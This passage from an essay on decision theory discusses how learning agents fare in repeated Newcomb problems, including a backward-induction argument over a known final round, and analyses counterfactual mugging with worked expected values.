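As the discount factor approaches 1, the losses a player takes while learning become negligible. Judging learners in this limit is sensible, and it separates a player who leaves the exit game from one who loses forever. But by this standard, a player who leaves after two losses is no better than one who leaves after 2,000. The standard also gives no weight to what an agent does in any single round, so we can't use it to determine whether a one-boxer or a two-boxer chooses correctly in a problem that happens once.

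Demski objected that at the end of the series, when an agent expects never to face another such problem, future rewards no longer give it a reason to take one box. The predictor can predict this, so the agent ends up with less than an agent that predictably takes one box.

A known final round can also remove the reason to one-box in earlier rounds. Suppose that there are ten rounds and that the predictor works out what a look-ahead CDT player will do. The player will take both boxes in the tenth round, because there is no later round to influence, so she leaves the opaque box empty. One-boxing in the ninth round can't earn a full box in the tenth, so the player takes both boxes in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The player collects $10,000 in total. The same player would have collected $9,001,000 from a copying predictor who left the first box empty,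 because she would have kept filling the box after each one-boxing choice, however few rounds remained.

### Outcomes the player never sees

In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the player $10,000, but only if she predicts that the player would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she explains the rules and asks for the $100.

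Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, the player knows that it won't get the $10,000. Paying can neither cause that reward nor be evidence of it, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing unless the player committed itself earlier.

Repetition helps some learners. Over 1,000 tosses, someone who always pays gains about $4.95 million and someone who always refuses gains nothing. A learner that compares whole policies over long stretches will notice the difference. One that keeps an average for each action probably won't, because it makes a decision only when the coin lands tails, and in those rounds paying always yields −$100 and refusing always yields 0. Kosoy saw a similar difficulty in the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor responds to the probability of a choice, since an agent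 can hardly discover that from experience. She has also said that a later development of her theory pays the mugger.

But a player who pays in the repeated version may have an ordinary causal reason to do so. If the predictor forms her opinion from the player's past conduct, paying $100 makes later payments of $10,000 more likely, just as one-boxing leads the copying predictor to fill the box. In a single mugging there are no later payments, so a player who pays ends up $100 poorer than one who refuses. Neither player ever sees what the predictor would have done if the coin had landed heads.
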